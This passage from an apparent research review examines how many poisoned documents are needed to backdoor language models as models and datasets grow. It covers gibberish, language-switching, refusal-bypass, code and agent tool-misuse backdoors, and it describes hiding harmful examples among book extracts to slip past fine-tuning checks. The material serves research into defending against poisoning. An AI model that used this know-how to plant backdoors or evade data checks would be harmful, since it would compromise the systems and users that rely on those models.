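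This confirms that the wider models had learned general solutions, but it is weak evidence about why narrow models fail. The researchers compared model sizes using about ten examples per batch. At that frequency, small models learn the comparison task in much the same way as large ones, only less efficiently. For addition, the researchers summed the modes over all layers, which puts the smallest model at a disadvantage because it has fewer layers.

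### The gradient measurements

The most direct test of interference compares gradients. Huang and colleagues worked with a set of neurons in the first layer, the layer that most affected the models' answers, and chose the neurons with the largest gradients. They averaged the gradient of the comparison task over all 10,000 pairs to obtain a task direction, $g_r$. They then split each batch's gradient into a part from the task's tokens and a part $g_{nt}$ from all other tokens, and computed the cosine between the second part and the task direction:

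$$\cos(g_{nt}, g_r) = \frac{g_{nt}\cdot g_r}{\|g_{nt}\|\,\|g_r\|}$$

A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. The cosine between the gradient from ordinary text and the task direction was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the model with 20 million parameters and 0.00008 ± 0.02 in the model with 1 billion, so ordinary text produced gradients almost at right angles to the task in the larger model. When a batch contained task examples, the cosine between its whole gradient and the task direction was 0.04 ± 0.04 at 300 million parameters and 0.08 ± 0.02 at 1 billion, so the task's signal was clearer in the larger model.

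The small model's average cosine of 0.10 is not evidence that ordinary text undoes the task, because a positive cosine means that a small step on ordinary text also lowers the task's loss. The argument for interference depends instead on the cosine's wide variation between batches. Huang and colleagues attribute the overlap to random collisions, which would push the task's neurons back and forth.

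Some of the reduction in these swings is geometric. Two random directions in $n$ dimensions typically have a cosine of around $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the larger model's layers are about 11 times as wide. If the researchers selected the same number of neurons from each model, width alone would shrink the swings by a factor of about 3.3, compared with the measured factor of about 4.5. This is consistent with the theory, which says that width provides extra room. But a cosine doesn't measure the length of the gradients, so it doesn't test the theory's other claim, that common tasks produce weaker gradients once a large model has learned them.

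Huang and colleagues describe their results as supporting evidence. They found little interference on the selected neurons, which may not represent the whole network. They chose frequencies similar to those of tasks that OLMo already learns, so extremely rare tasks could behave differently. They also did not test larger models or over-trained ones (models trained on far more data than is compute-optimal), although their small models were, strictly speaking, over-trained. A full run uses about 30,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and about 45 for the largest, so the comparison does not separate a model's size from how much of its capacity is already used.

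### Spare capacity and size

Marek and colleagues found that their small models forgot more once they had little unused capacity. To separate the effect of size from how well the models predicted text, they also trained models of different sizes to the same pretraining loss. The larger ones forgot less, presumably because they had more unused capacity.

Replay, which means continuing to train on old material alongside the new, affected retention much more than model size did. Pretraining on a mixture constantly replays common material, but it replays rare material too seldom to protect it much from being forgotten. Poisoned examples aren't replayed at all once later training leaves them out.

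Work on continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another without returning to earlier ones, gives less support to the idea that wider networks forget less. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia and colleagues, 2025) summarises the conflicting results. Ramasesh and colleagues (2022) found that scale reduced forgetting in pretrained models but not in models trained from scratch. Mirzadeh and colleagues then reported that greater width did help networks trained from scratch, and Wenger and colleagues replied that the benefit disappeared with longer training.

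Graldi and colleagues explain the conflict by how much a network's internal features change during training. A network is "lazy" if its features barely change and "rich" if they change substantially. They trained image classifiers on a sequence of tasks, using two rules for setting the initial weights and learning rates at each width. Under the first rule, wider networks were lazier and forgot less. Under the second, networks stayed rich at every width, and extra width did not reduce forgetting.

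Laziness does not easily explain the OLMo results, because the larger models had learned more task features. In continual learning, the old tasks also disappear from the training data, whereas in OLMo the rare task keeps coming back. The experiments by Graldi and colleagues therefore give reason for caution about persistence in the strict sense, since a wide network may retain a rare task between exposures and still lose it once the training data changes.

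### How quickly memories fade

*Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022) reported forgetting during language-model training well before the OLMo experiments. The researchers trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They showed each model one batch of unseen text, then resumed normal training and tracked how many of the batch's tokens the model still predicted correctly. The number fell quickly, then levelled off at a higher value in larger models. However, the measure also counts tokens that a model could predict without having seen the batch, and larger models can predict more of those, so the higher value is not purely due to memory.

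*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) provides a cleaner comparison. It estimates how training on a piece of text affects a model, both immediately and later in training. In Pythia, another family of open language models, lasting memorisation was weaker in smaller models and absent in the model with 70 million parameters.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked individual facts by inserting descriptions of fictional people and places, such as a government of Mars, into the training data while continuing to pretrain OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Some descriptions appeared ten times, once every 100 steps. Each appearance raised the probability that the models assigned to the facts, but part of the gain faded before the next appearance. They infer a "learnability threshold",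 an interval between appearances beyond which a fact's gains fade before they can accumulate, however long training lasts.

The fading was slower than in the one-neuron model, where what the model learns from a rare example shrinks by a constant factor with every update. In Chang and colleagues' runs, each tenfold increase in training after the last exposure erased roughly a quarter of the original gain. One possible reason is that a large network stores a fact along many directions and other text disturbs some of them much less than others, so the most disturbed parts fade first and the rest last longer.

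Both models forgot at a similar rate per tenfold increase in further training, but the larger one retained more. For descriptions repeated word for word and inserted midway through pretraining, the fitted lines imply that after another billion tokens the 7-billion-parameter model kept about 50% of its gain and the smaller model about 38%. Extended to zero, the lines imply that the larger model would lose all of its gain after about 105 billion tokens and the smaller after 40 billion, though the researchers measured only about 6 billion. The larger model also gained more from each exposure. Some of the difference in forgetting may be due to learning rate rather than size, because OLMo's larger model normally trains at a lower rate, and Chang and colleagues found that lower rates slow forgetting.

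A model can lose most of the effect of each exposure to a document and still accumulate what remains. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran the last 50 billion tokens of training for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, replacing a small part of the data with inserted documents. They compared the result with the original run, which otherwise used the same data. Documents inserted in the first sixth of the run kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. Yet for papers inserted up to 32 times, the final effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of exposures. They tested only one model size, so they cannot show whether the effect would accumulate as steadily in a smaller model.

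Other training text affects some memories more than others. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) compares frequently repeated and rare passages that Pythia models memorised. The rest of the training data worked less strongly against the rare passages, which may be why the models remembered them after so few exposures. This supports the interference account, though it also suggests that a memory's survival depends on its content as well as on the size of the model. In the same analysis, weight decay, a routine step that shrinks parameters slightly at every update, worked against the frequently repeated passages. The toy theory does not include weight decay.

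Later training text can also make a model recall something it had forgotten. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports that language models repeatedly forget and re-memorise email addresses during training. Some forgotten addresses became extractable again after the models trained on text that shared fragments with them. Whether the finished model retains a rare item may therefore depend partly on when training stops.

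### Rival explanations

Several studies of memorisation fit the idea that larger models need fewer examples, which researchers call sample efficiency. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) found that a 3-billion-parameter model needed about 32 exposures to memorise a passage word for word, while an 8-billion-parameter model needed about 16. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), models with 1 to 13 billion parameters memorised under 1% of a set of documents after six passes, while two models with 70 billion memorised 47% and 67%. A model with 405 billion parameters memorised more slowly than the 70-billion models, perhaps because the researchers had not adjusted the training settings for its size. These results do not distinguish between learning more from each exposure and forgetting less between exposures.

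If larger models were only more sample-efficient, small models would eventually catch up. Huang and colleagues plotted the loss on the comparison task against the loss on ordinary text. At 10 to 100 examples per batch, all sizes followed roughly the same curve, so sample efficiency can account for the differences between them. At one example per batch, the smaller models left the shared curve one after another and levelled off at different losses. Reduced interference in larger models would produce this pattern, but the levelling off might not be permanent. The learning rate fell during the run, and in grokking a network can appear stuck for a long time before it improves.

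In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained small Pythia-type models for much longer, on web text mixed with 320,000 invented biographies. With the share of biographies held fixed, models below a certain size memorised almost none of them, while models above it memorised most. When biographies made up 20% of the data, each one accounted for only about 0.00006% of the tokens. At that share, a model with 70 million parameters had still memorised almost none after 512 billion tokens, by which point it had been trained on each biography about 3,000 times.

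An inability to represent the solution does not explain the small networks' failures either. The same 70-million-parameter model learned many of the biographies when they made up a larger share of the data, and small OLMo models followed the same course as large ones when the comparison task was common enough. The evidence from modular addition is less clear, because the smaller models did not generalise on it even when it appeared often in the data.

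Gu and colleagues' own explanation is that a model with limited capacity uses it where it reduces the total loss most. Below the critical size, learning web text better reduces the loss more than learning another biography. This closely resembles the ranking of features by utility in the toy theory. They also found that models memorised more biographies in total when some were randomly removed from the data, so that the rest appeared more often. But their explanation describes only the best use of capacity at the end of training. It doesn't require a model to learn a biography and then lose it, so it doesn't explain why the spacing of examples should matter.

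| Explanation | Can a small model catch up with more training? | Can it learn the task if the task is more common? | Do wider gaps hurt at equal frequency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample efficiency | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expressive power | No | No | No |
| Allocation of capacity | No | Yes | No |
| Interference | No | Yes | Yes, especially in small models |
| Observed | Not in Gu and colleagues' long runs | Yes for biographies and comparison | Yes in OLMo, barely in Tirumala and colleagues' test |

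Only the last column separates interference from allocation of capacity, and the evidence there conflicts. Tirumala and colleagues tested spacing on a model with 125 million parameters by repeatedly injecting a whole set of held-out text. Spacing changed the level at which forgetting stopped by only about a tenth of a percentage point, whereas more repetitions changed it by about one point. Their text was ordinary prose similar to the rest of the training data, so most of it may have faced little interference. An invented task has no such support from the surrounding data, and a backdoor is probably closer to an invented task than to ordinary prose in that respect.

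Wider networks may also have a head start in learning rare tasks. Huang and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work by Edelman and colleagues, in which a wider network is more likely to start with some units that already lean towards the right features by chance. A wider network would then need fewer examples to learn a rare task, even if networks of every size forgot equally fast. An experiment could distinguish this head start from better retention by first teaching models of several sizes the same rare task equally well, then varying how long ordinary training continues before the next example of that task.

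## How many poisoned documents are needed as models and datasets grow

Developers normally train larger models on more text. In the toy theory, extra width helps a rare lesson but extra text lowers its utility, so the net effect depends on how fast the network and the data each grow. Huang and colleagues do not work this out, so the calculation below is an extrapolation from their theory.

### An extrapolation from the toy theory

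Suppose $n$ poisoned documents sit among $D$ tokens of training data. Their frequency is proportional to $n/D$, and so is their utility. To keep the lesson, the network must be at least as wide as the critical width, which means that the poison's utility must match that of the weakest common feature the network holds. If the utility of the $i$-th common feature falls as $i^{-a}$, that weakest feature has a utility proportional to $N^{-a}$ in a network of width $N$. The smallest sufficient count is then

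$$n_{\min} \propto D\,N^{-a}$$

At a fixed depth, the number of parameters $P$ grows as the square of the width, because each layer connects roughly $N$ units to $N$ others. So $N$ grows as $P^{1/2}$. Compute-optimal training sets $D = 20P$, which gives

$$n_{\min} \propto P\cdot P^{-a/2} = P^{\,1-a/2}$$

If the dataset grows with the model, the number of poisoned documents needed falls with size when $a$ is above 2, stays flat when $a$ is 2, and rises when $a$ is below 2. With the dataset size $D$ fixed, the number needed is proportional to $P^{-a/2}$, which falls as $P$ grows for any positive $a$.

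To see how much this matters, suppose that a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion tokens of data needs 200 poisoned documents. The theory then gives these counts for a model with 13 billion parameters:

| Common utilities fall as | Count with compute-optimal data | Count with the same 12 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $1/i$ | 930 | 43 |
| $1/i^{1.5}$ | 430 | 20 |
| $1/i^2$ | 200 | 9 |
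| $1/i^3$ | 43 | 2 |

Nobody has measured $a$ for web text, but we can estimate it roughly from how loss falls with model size. In the toy theory, the remaining loss is the total utility of the features that don't fit, which falls as $N^{-(a-1)}$, or $P^{-(a-1)/2}$. The loss of real language models also falls as a power of $P$. If we write this as $P^{-\alpha}$, matching the exponents gives $a = 1 + 2\alpha$. Huang and colleagues quote an $\alpha$ of about 0.46, which gives $a \approx 1.9$, and Gu and colleagues measured 0.283 on their own data, which gives $a \approx 1.6$. Over the same 22-fold increase in size, the count needed would rise by about 13% with the larger $a$ and would nearly double with the smaller.

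This result depends heavily on the assumption that capacity grows as the square root of $P$. Gu and colleagues instead treat capacity as proportional to the number of parameters. In their theory, the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact falls as $P^{-(1+\alpha)}$. They tested this with 10,000 invented biographies in 100 groups, each group appearing at a different rate, and looked for the point at which a model's recall dropped below 80%. The threshold frequency fell as the 1.15th power of model size, close to the predicted 1.28. If data grow in proportion to the model, a power of 1.15 means that the count needed falls as $P^{-0.15}$, or by a little over a third across the 22-fold range. Replacing the square root with simple proportionality in the toy theory gives the same formula as theirs. So whether the predicted count rises or falls turns on how many features a network of a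 given size can store, which is poorly understood. (Real models usually get deeper as well as wider. If depth grew in step with width, $P$ would grow as $N^3$ and the count would be flat at $a = 3$.)

A deeper problem with the mapping is that the critical width determines only whether a network can hold a lesson after unlimited training, not whether a few hundred exposures are enough to learn it. In the two-neuron example, the network needed about 230 rare updates to capture half of the rare signal even though nothing interfered. A real attack needs enough poisoned documents for the network both to learn the lesson and to hold it. The number needed for learning may not depend on the size of the model or its data, even if the number needed for holding does. If so, and if learning takes more documents, the threshold will be flat whatever the value of $a$.

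### The 72 pretraining runs

Souly and colleagues pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly the compute-optimal amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination with three random seeds. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data, for a total of 72 models.

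The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers chose this crude behaviour because they could measure it in a pretrained model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. They measured it by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

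With 250 poisoned documents, models of all four sizes finished training with a perplexity increase of more than 200. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The attack worked just as well on the larger model, even though the poisoned share of its training data was more than twenty times smaller.

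With 250 poisoned documents, the smallest model was, if anything, the hardest to poison. In Anthropic's published curves, it began to produce gibberish only about three quarters of the way through training and reached an increase of about 240, while the two largest models began sooner and reached 400 to 500. With 500 documents, the difference disappeared, and all four sizes responded at about the same stage of training and ended between roughly 355 and 460.

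"Near-constant", the term in the title of Souly and colleagues' paper, is a fair description, but they tested only widely spaced counts of poisoned documents. The true threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 250 at each size, so it could have risen or fallen by a factor of up to 2.5 across the 22-fold range of sizes without changing which runs succeeded. The number of documents needed could therefore scale as any power of $P$ between about −0.3 and +0.3. This range includes the powers implied by the two loss measurements (0.04 and 0.22) and by Gu and colleagues' threshold (−0.15), so the final results are consistent with all three.

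### Is capacity offsetting dilution?

The number of poisoned documents needed would stay constant if larger models were better at retaining what they learn from rare examples and this exactly offset the greater dilution. It would also stay constant if neither dilution nor model size mattered much. Enlarging the model and its data together can't distinguish these explanations. The runs with half and double the data are especially useful because they vary the data at a fixed model size, which can distinguish them.

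With double the compute-optimal amount of data, 250 poisoned documents were enough at both 600 million and 2 billion parameters, whereas the toy theory predicts that more than 400 would be needed. At a fixed width, the theory makes the number needed proportional to the amount of data, so going from half to double the compute-optimal amount should quadruple it, and 100 documents were too few with half the data. In Anthropic's plots, the 600-million-parameter model began producing gibberish after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whichever amount of clean text it was trained on.

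So extra clean text protected these models much less than the toy theory predicts, and there was little dilution for greater capacity to offset. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models may still be easier to poison if additional clean data dampens the attack at least slightly, but their results don't establish whether it does. They also tested only a narrow, fourfold range of data, and only on the two smaller model sizes.

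The number of poisoned documents needed could also stay flat even if model size has no effect. In the nonlinear classifier that Seddik and Seddik solved, a trigger needs to be only about twice as strong to offset a twentyfold drop in the share of poisoned data. If the trigger was already stronger than necessary, experimenters would see no change in attack success.

Gu and colleagues found that how quickly a model learns can depend on the number of examples it sees when their share of the data is high, but also on the share itself when it is low. They varied the share of biographies in the training data of a 70-million-parameter model and recorded how many steps it took to reach a given accuracy. When biographies made up more than 40% of the data, halving their share doubled the number of steps, so the model needed a constant number of exposures. Below 40%, the number of steps rose much faster.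 At 25%, the model needed more than 2.9 times as many steps as expected from a power law fitted to the higher shares.

Souly and colleagues may have tested the gibberish backdoor only at poisoned shares of the training data where the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant, and that number could change at a lower share. If so, the shares they tested were not low enough to settle the question for the largest models. *Hubble* reports that Meta's Llama 3 models were trained on 15 trillion tokens. At that scale, 420,000 poisoned tokens would be about 0.000003% of the data, less than one-fiftieth of the lowest share in the experiment.

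### How the poison is spread through training

For the backdoor that switches from English to German, Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining Pythia-6.9B from halfway through its original run. They varied how many batches contained poison (every batch, every second or every fifth) and how much of each poisoned batch was poison (10%, 25% or 50%). In another comparison, over 300 steps, they varied the overall poison share from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, even when one had seen far more clean text.

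The one clear exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples when they filled more of each batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on the poison, so packing many examples into one step wastes some of them. This supports the earlier doubt about Huang and colleagues' spacing experiments, in which wide gaps between rare examples also meant that many arrived in one update. This effect matters less for real attacks, because a few hundred documents scattered through a web corpus would rarely share a batch.

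The researchers also trained the model on fully poisoned batches after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 pretraining batches. With the learning rate held constant, four such batches were enough for a high success rate at all three points, and the model was no harder to poison after four times as much clean training. But four batches hold about 4,000 examples, many more than the 250 documents in the pretraining runs, so the number that stays constant depends on the behaviour and on how the poison is arranged.

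The poison's effect faded slowly once training returned to clean data. In one test, the researchers inserted five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, then finished the original schedule on clean text. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each tenfold increase in clean steps lowered the rate by a similar amount. The facts that Chang and colleagues inserted into OLMo faded in much the same way.

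During this clean training, the model soon stopped responding to words that merely resembled the trigger, while the real trigger still worked on many prompts. A backdoor planted early in pretraining might therefore be harder to notice by accident than one planted at the end, even if it is also less reliable. In Souly and colleagues' own small test of post-training, 250 steps of fine-tuning the model to answer German questions in English brought the success rate of the language-switching backdoor close to zero.

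### Fine-tuning on up to 100,000 clean examples

Fine-tuning takes little compute, so Souly and colleagues could vary the amount of clean data much more. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They mixed the poisoned examples at random with 1,000 to 100,000 clean ones. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and the hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference.

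They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the language-switching backdoor. The success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

The researchers searched for simple formulas that fit the success rates. In the fine-tuning formulas, the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate grows as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. Under the Llama formula, a hundred times as much data requires only three or four more poisoned examples. The slow growth is more trustworthy than the exact numbers. The GPT-3.5 Turbo formula predicts an 80% success rate at 32 to 37 examples, but the researchers measured 50 to 90, and they warn that small changes to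 the data could produce a different formula. The best formula for the Pythia experiments did not include dataset size.

The design also limits what we can conclude about dilution from the Llama result. For every poisoned example, the researchers included one harmful request without the trigger, answered by a refusal. The rest of the clean data consisted of harmless instructions, so enlarging the dataset added unrelated material but kept the ratio of triggered compliance to ordinary refusal at one to one. The result shows that unrelated examples do little to dilute a backdoor, but adding many more refusals might have diluted it more.

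Learning rate affected the number of poisoned examples needed much more than the amount of clean data did. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, lowering the learning-rate multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Developers usually train larger models at lower learning rates. If the same relationship holds in pretraining, those lower rates would make large models harder to poison and could hide a tendency for size itself to make them easier to poison.

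The order of the examples also mattered, and poison spread evenly through fine-tuning worked best. When all of it came at the end, 100 examples were enough to install the backdoor at a constant learning rate, but 20 were not. When it came at the beginning, later training on harmless instructions gradually removed the backdoor, and the success rate was close to zero after 100,000 harmless examples. Even 20 poisoned examples had some effect when they came first, however. The researchers have no good explanation, but suggest that training on harmless instructions first may have made the backdoor harder to learn.

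### Harder behaviours need more poison

The figure of 250 documents is specific to the gibberish backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes an AI agent misuse one of its software tools. It reports 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 harmless ones. The backdoor counted as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered prompts.

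No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level. Even at 49% of the training data, 750 examples were too few, and the backdoor commonly took hold only from about 1,000. Grouping the runs by poison share showed no steady trend. Near the threshold, whether the backdoor took hold depended on the random seed, and the training loss did not predict the outcome. Harmless data did, however, keep the backdoor tied to its trigger. An attacker who used more poison than harmless data risked producing a model that misbehaved even without the trigger.

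Hu and colleagues found that much larger numbers of poisoned documents in pretraining could fail to produce an agent backdoor. They trained 4-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and measured success after all post-training, again under the 32-attempt rule. They used a weaker version of the attack than the one that reached 92.7%. It succeeded on 20.0% of prompts when 0.1% of the data was poisoned, on 0.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents (0.01% of the data), and on 1.4% with 2,500.

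These were single runs, so the difference between 0.8% and 1.4% is probably noise. The gap between these rates and 20% is less likely to be noise, but it doesn't show how much poison the model needed to learn the behaviour. A low rate after post-training could mean that the model never learned the backdoor, or that post-training weakened it. The rates before post-training don't show which happened, because a pretrained model seldom acts as an agent. Even the model with the most poison succeeded on only 0.2% of prompts at that stage.

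These results weaken any prediction about dangerous behaviours in today's largest models. The number of poisoned examples needed for each behaviour may still stay constant as models and datasets grow, but vary between behaviours from dozens of examples to many thousands of documents.

### Why a flat count means more risk per document

If an attack needs the same number of poisoned documents at every scale, the share of the dataset that must be poisoned falls as datasets grow. Suppose that one web document in every 250,000 carries the same poison, and that documents average 1,000 tokens. The 12 billion training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model would then include 48 poisoned documents, too few for the gibberish backdoor. The 260 billion tokens for a 13-billion-parameter model would include 1,040, about four times as many as the attack needs, so the same contamination rate would backdoor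 only the larger model.

Souly and colleagues argue that a larger dataset gives attackers more places to plant poison, while the amount they need to plant stays the same. The argument is strongest for poison that many people spread, or that one person spreads widely. An attacker who controls exactly 250 pages gains less from the growth of datasets, because the extra clean text doesn't defeat the attack but the number of poisoned pages doesn't grow.

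Anthropic adds that the attacker's main obstacle was rarely the number of documents, but getting any material into the training set at all. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. The flat count also changes what a defender's data filter has to achieve, because a filter that misses a constant fraction of poison lets through more poisoned documents as the dataset grows.

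### Dilution in memorised text

*Hubble* provides the best evidence that dilution matters. It inserted the same book passages, biographies, test questions and other text into a 100-billion-token corpus and a 500-billion-token corpus, repeating each item up to 256 times. For the same number of repeats, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger corpus memorised less on nearly every test than the one trained on the smaller corpus.

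*Hubble* concludes that memorisation depends on how often an item occurs relative to the size of the corpus. Its comparison at equal counts shows that count alone is not enough, but doesn't establish that only the share matters. That would require an item repeated 20 times in the smaller corpus to be memorised as strongly as one repeated 100 times in the larger. On the 500-billion-token corpus, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised items after fewer repeats than the 1-billion-parameter model did. *Hubble* therefore shows both sides of the trade-off in the toy theory, since more data weakened the memorisation of rare items and a larger model strengthened it.

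One possible reason the backdoor experiments found so little dilution is that a backdoor with 500 poisoned documents is so far past its threshold that some dilution makes no visible difference. *Hubble*, by contrast, detects small changes in how well a model predicts a passage after only a few repeats. This difference cannot be the whole explanation, because Souly and colleagues' models also began to respond after similar numbers of poisoned documents when they had different amounts of clean data.

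A more important difference may be what the model has to learn. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' runs all teach one simple rule that the model can apply to any prompt, whereas a biography contains several arbitrary details that the model has to store exactly. A biography also looks like millions of others, so ordinary text keeps changing the parameters that a model uses to recall it. Clean text seldom changes what a model has learned about an unusual trigger. On this view, adding clean data weakens what a model has learned only to the extent that the clean data use the same features.

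*Hubble* also shows how much timing can matter when the count is fixed. It includes 1-billion-parameter models trained with the inserted text in only one part of the run. Text that appeared only in the first quarter was not memorised by the finished model, while text confined to the last quarter was memorised more strongly than the same text spread throughout. Souly and colleagues scattered their poisoned documents over the whole run, so some appeared near the end. If all 250 had appeared in the first quarter, the backdoor in the finished model might have been much weaker.

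### Damage without a threshold

Poison can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. This sort of damage builds up gradually with the poison share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured it in models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, trained on 8.7 billion to 39.9 billion tokens. They added gibberish or language-switching poison at higher shares than backdoor studies use. For each poisoned model, they trained a clean one with the same architecture, token budget and schedule, and compared perplexity on clean text. Write $\varepsilon$ for the poison share and $\Delta$ for the relative increase in perplexity. The results roughly followed a power law,

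$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{m}$$

with an exponent $m$ that was not a whole number.

That is surprising, because the simplest argument gives $m = 2$. A fully trained clean model is at a minimum of the loss. A small share $\varepsilon$ of poison shifts its parameters by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$, and near a smooth minimum the loss rises as the square of the distance. Halving the poison share should therefore cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues prove that this holds for a broad class of smooth losses, so a fractional exponent must come from something the smooth-loss argument doesn't account for.

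Their candidate is rare but very informative clean data. In a regression problem simple enough to solve, extreme examples carry useful signal, and the learner clips every example at a level $\tau$. A high $\tau$ keeps more of the rare signal but gives each poisoned example more influence. When the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples, the extra error is

$$\Delta = K\tau^{-q} + C'\varepsilon\,\tau^2$$

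where $K$ and $C'$ are constants and $q$ is larger when extreme examples are rarer. With the best choice of $\tau$, the damage grows as $\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$. If there are plentiful data for every feature, it grows as $\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$. For $q = 2$ the exponents are 1/2 and 1, so a hundredfold cut in the poison share reduces the damage only tenfold when data per feature are scarce, but a hundredfold when they are plentiful.

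The number of clean examples per feature bears directly on whether the count or the share of poisoned documents matters. When a feature has only a few clean examples, a single poisoned one can dominate it, and clean data about other features don't help. The poison share then determines how many features are affected. When every feature has many clean examples, they outweigh the poison everywhere, and the share determines how strongly each feature shifts. A rare trigger resembles the first case, which would help explain why large amounts of clean text did little to protect Souly and colleagues' models. Halder and colleagues suggest that limited training time has the same effect as clipping in a real language model, but this rests on assumptions they have not yet confirmed.

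In their experiments, both the exponent $m$ and the constant $C$ increased with model size. A larger model can therefore be more fragile at high poison shares but less fragile at low ones, because a larger exponent makes the damage shrink faster as the share falls. As an invented example, suppose that $\Delta = \varepsilon$ for a small model and $\Delta = 4\varepsilon^{1.3}$ for a large one. The damage is greater in the large model at shares above about 1%, but only half as great at 0.1%.

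Larger models also trained on more tokens, and the exponent drifted during training, so some of the apparent effect of size may come from longer training. The published settings list a budget of 39.9 billion tokens for the largest model, about twice what the researchers' own formula gives for its size.

If the share of poisoned data is only large enough to plant a simple backdoor, this kind of damage would probably be too small to notice. Souly and colleagues tested Pythia-6.9B before and after they planted the language-switching backdoor, and its score changed by at most one percentage point on each of eight standard benchmarks.

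## Whether larger models pick up harmful fine-tuning examples faster

In pretraining experiments, the amount of data usually grows with the model, so it is hard to tell which of the two changed the result. Fine-tuning allows a cleaner comparison because researchers can take pretrained models of several sizes and train them all on the same few thousand examples, keeping the number and share of poisoned examples the same for every model. Most such studies end by measuring how much bad behaviour a model has learned after a few passes through the data.

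### Twenty-four models on the same data

Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models came from eight families: two generations each of Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, three of Meta's Llama, and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. All had already gone through safety fine-tuning. Each training set held 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were poisoned, so no model was trained on more than 100 distinct poisoned examples.

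The researchers built three kinds of training set. To simulate malicious fine-tuning, they hid harmful demonstrations among extracts from books, as a customer might do to get past a provider's checks. To simulate imperfect curation, they mixed the same extracts with hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden. To simulate deliberate contamination, they used coding tasks that taught the model a backdoor, so that it wrote safe code when the prompt gave one year and insecure code when it gave the following year.

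After each epoch (one full pass through the training set), an automated grader scored the model's answers. Harmful answers scored from 0 to 1, and the other two behaviours from −1 to 1. Subtracting the model's score before fine-tuning gave the learned score, which the researchers then related to model size with a regression:

$$\text{learned score} = \alpha_s + \gamma_\varepsilon + \beta \log P$$

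$P$ is the number of parameters, $\alpha_s$ accounts for differences between families, and $\gamma_\varepsilon$ accounts for differences between poison shares. The slope $\beta$ therefore reflects differences between large and small models of the same family. An asterisk marks slopes that are significant at the 5% level.

| Training set | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
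| Harmful demonstrations | 0.037* | 0.062* | 0.056* | 0.061* | 0.063* |
| Political bias | 0.021 | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.039* | 0.040* |
| Code backdoor | 0.017 | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.026 | 0.024 |

Larger models learned more from the harmful demonstrations at every epoch, but the trend became significant for political bias only after the fourth epoch and never did for the backdoor. Bowen and colleagues do not state the base of the logarithm they applied to parameter count. If it is the natural logarithm, the usual default in statistical software, a model with ten times as many parameters scores about 0.15 higher on harmful answers after five epochs. If it is base 10, the difference is 0.063. The sample is also small, with eight model families averaging three sizes each, so the consistently positive slope deserves more trust than the exact significance levels.

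### What a higher score can mean

A larger model may get a higher learned score without having absorbed more from the poison, because the grader gives higher scores to harmful answers that are specific and convincing, and larger models write better answers to most requests. Two models that refuse equally often could therefore get different scores. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case in a comparison of Llama 3 models with and without post-training. After an attack, refusal rates were similar, but the post-trained models scored as more harmful, apparently because their answers were better.

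The harmless examples may also contribute to the harmful behaviour, since Hossain and colleagues confirm earlier findings that fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken a model's refusals. Bowen and colleagues subtract the score each model had before fine-tuning, rather than the score of a copy trained only on the book extracts, so their measure includes any such weakening. They raise the related possibility that safety fine-tuning may simply be easier to remove from larger models, and suggest testing whether the size trend is stronger for harmful than for harmless behaviour.

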